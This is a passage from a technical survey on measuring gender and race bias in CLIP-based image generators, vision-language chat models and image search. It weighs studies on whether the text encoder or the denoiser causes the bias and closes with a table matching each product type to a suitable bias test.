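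That score is cross-modal, but for six occupations they also used a text-only score, the difference between the neutral prompt's similarity to the male version of the prompt and its similarity to the female version. The corresponding difference for generated images was larger, and they conclude that the denoiser amplifies the text encoder's bias. The larger difference doesn't establish this, because text-text and image-image cosines have no common scale.

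Their fine-tuning experiment is better evidence. They left the denoiser unchanged and adjusted the text encoder until neutral prompts were equally close to the average pictures of each group. Their score for unequal representation, where zero means equal shares, fell from 0.73 to 0.30 for gender and from 0.54 to 0.18 for race. On prompts that did not follow their template, the gender score fell less, from 0.61 to 0.48. Because the training target came from pictures, as with Berg and colleagues' tokens, the result does not show where the bias began.

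One method they compare against, Biased-prompts, avoids this problem because it uses only phrases to find the direction it removes. This projection, described earlier, cut the gender score of Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 0.85 to 0.43 and the race score from 0.63 to 0.49, although the pictures matched their prompts slightly less well. Removing a gender direction found entirely within the text encoder therefore has a considerable effect on the pictures.

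Researchers disagree about how much of the bias comes from the text encoder. *FAIRT2V* (2026) identifies it as the main source in video generators, based on a correlation between the gender lean of CLIP's text vectors for 16 occupations and gender shifts in the videos. But *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026) cites evidence that the denoiser has its own gender bias regardless of the prompt, and finds that correcting both the text encoder and the denoiser works better than correcting either one.

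A correlation like the one in *FAIRT2V* could arise from the training data even if the bias came from the denoiser. Girrbach and colleagues generated 100 images for each of several thousand social categories with both Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. The share of women in LAION-400M images captioned with a category explained 64 percent of the variation in the share of women in version 1.1's images and 63 percent in version 1.4's, about as much as it explained in CLIP's scores. Both denoisers learned from related LAION data, so they could have picked up these patterns directly.

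A test of CLIP alone is less informative for newer image generators. FLUX.1-dev, the model used in *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026), has two text encoders, CLIP and the language model T5, so such a test covers only part of what guides the image.

Tests with handwritten prompts can also miss bias in generated images. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) presents a program that searches for prompts likely to reveal bias. It found prompts for which up to 76 percent of the people generated by debiased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were men, although the same models had looked balanced on handwritten prompts.

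### Image encoders inside chat models

A chat model that accepts pictures usually passes an image encoder's output to a language model, which writes the answer. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, compared what four such models wrote with the models' internal associations. They generated more than 800 pictures of people in 15 occupations, with each person's gender hidden, for example by full protective gear.

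Three of the four models almost always used neutral wording when asked to describe the person, but all four usually chose male when asked to guess male or female, even for occupations that mostly employ women. Women make up 92 percent of hairdressers in the United States, but the models chose male for 88 to 97 percent of the hairdresser pictures.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues measured the internal associations by taking the vectors for small parts of each picture at every layer of the language model and checking whether the closest words in a reference list were male or female. For florists, hairdressers and some other occupations, the associations leaned female in the middle layers, but the lean collapsed in the last layers and the models answered "male". An auditor would need to check both the middle layers and the answers to find this mismatch.

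Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that the associations come from the image encoder, because when a model received an occupation's name without a picture, the female association grew in the late layers instead of collapsing. This shows that pictures and words behave differently inside the language model, but the scores don't isolate the image encoder, because the team measured them after its output had entered the language model. An image-only test on the encoder's own output would isolate it.

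Removing a gender direction from the internal vectors in the middle layers made the models guess "female" less often. Adding a female direction turned a male guess into a female one, while adding a random direction of the same size did not. The associations in those layers therefore affect the answers, even when the final guess goes against them.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues are mainly concerned with products that reuse the vectors without generating text, such as image search, content ranking and automated screening of job applicants. Training a chat model to give neutral answers doesn't protect the people these products affect. It also doesn't help with a tool that uses only CLIP's image encoder to find similar pictures, where an image-only bias affects the results even if every image-text score is fair.

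### Which score to use for which product

The main measurement should come from the product's output. Association scores are more useful for finding the source of a problem and choosing which groups and stereotypes to test in more depth.

| Product | Main measurement | Useful association test |
|---|---|---|
| Image search by text | Each group's signed skew in the results users see | Image-as-target, on the projected vectors |
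| Labelling photos from a fixed list | How often each group receives each label, with the exact list and prompts | Image-as-target, with the labels as attributes |
| Finding similar pictures | Each group's share among the closest pictures | Image-only, on the vectors the product compares |
| Classifier trained on image vectors | Error rates for each group after training | Image-only, with a linear probe |
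| Image generator | Each group's share in the generated pictures, over many prompts | Text-only, on the vectors the denoiser receives |
| Captioning or chat model | Differences between groups in the answers, including forced guesses about unclear pictures | Image-only, on the encoder's output |

A bias test should use the same vectors as the product. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, gives the denoiser the text encoder's output for every token, before the projection into the joint space. A text-only test on the projected end-of-text vector could miss a bias that affects the images, or find one that doesn't. If a generator has two text encoders, the auditor should test each separately.

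The test pictures should also resemble the product's own. Ramos and colleagues sorted 4,614 pictures of people into groups by subject and measured bias in 29 CLIP models on each group. The models' gender-bias ranking on all the pictures correlated at 0.59 with their ranking on watermarked photos, but at −0.01 with their ranking on sports photos and −0.12 with their ranking on photos with guitars. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on the guitar photos, so a music shop that chose its search model by the overall score could pick the most gender-biased one for its catalogue.
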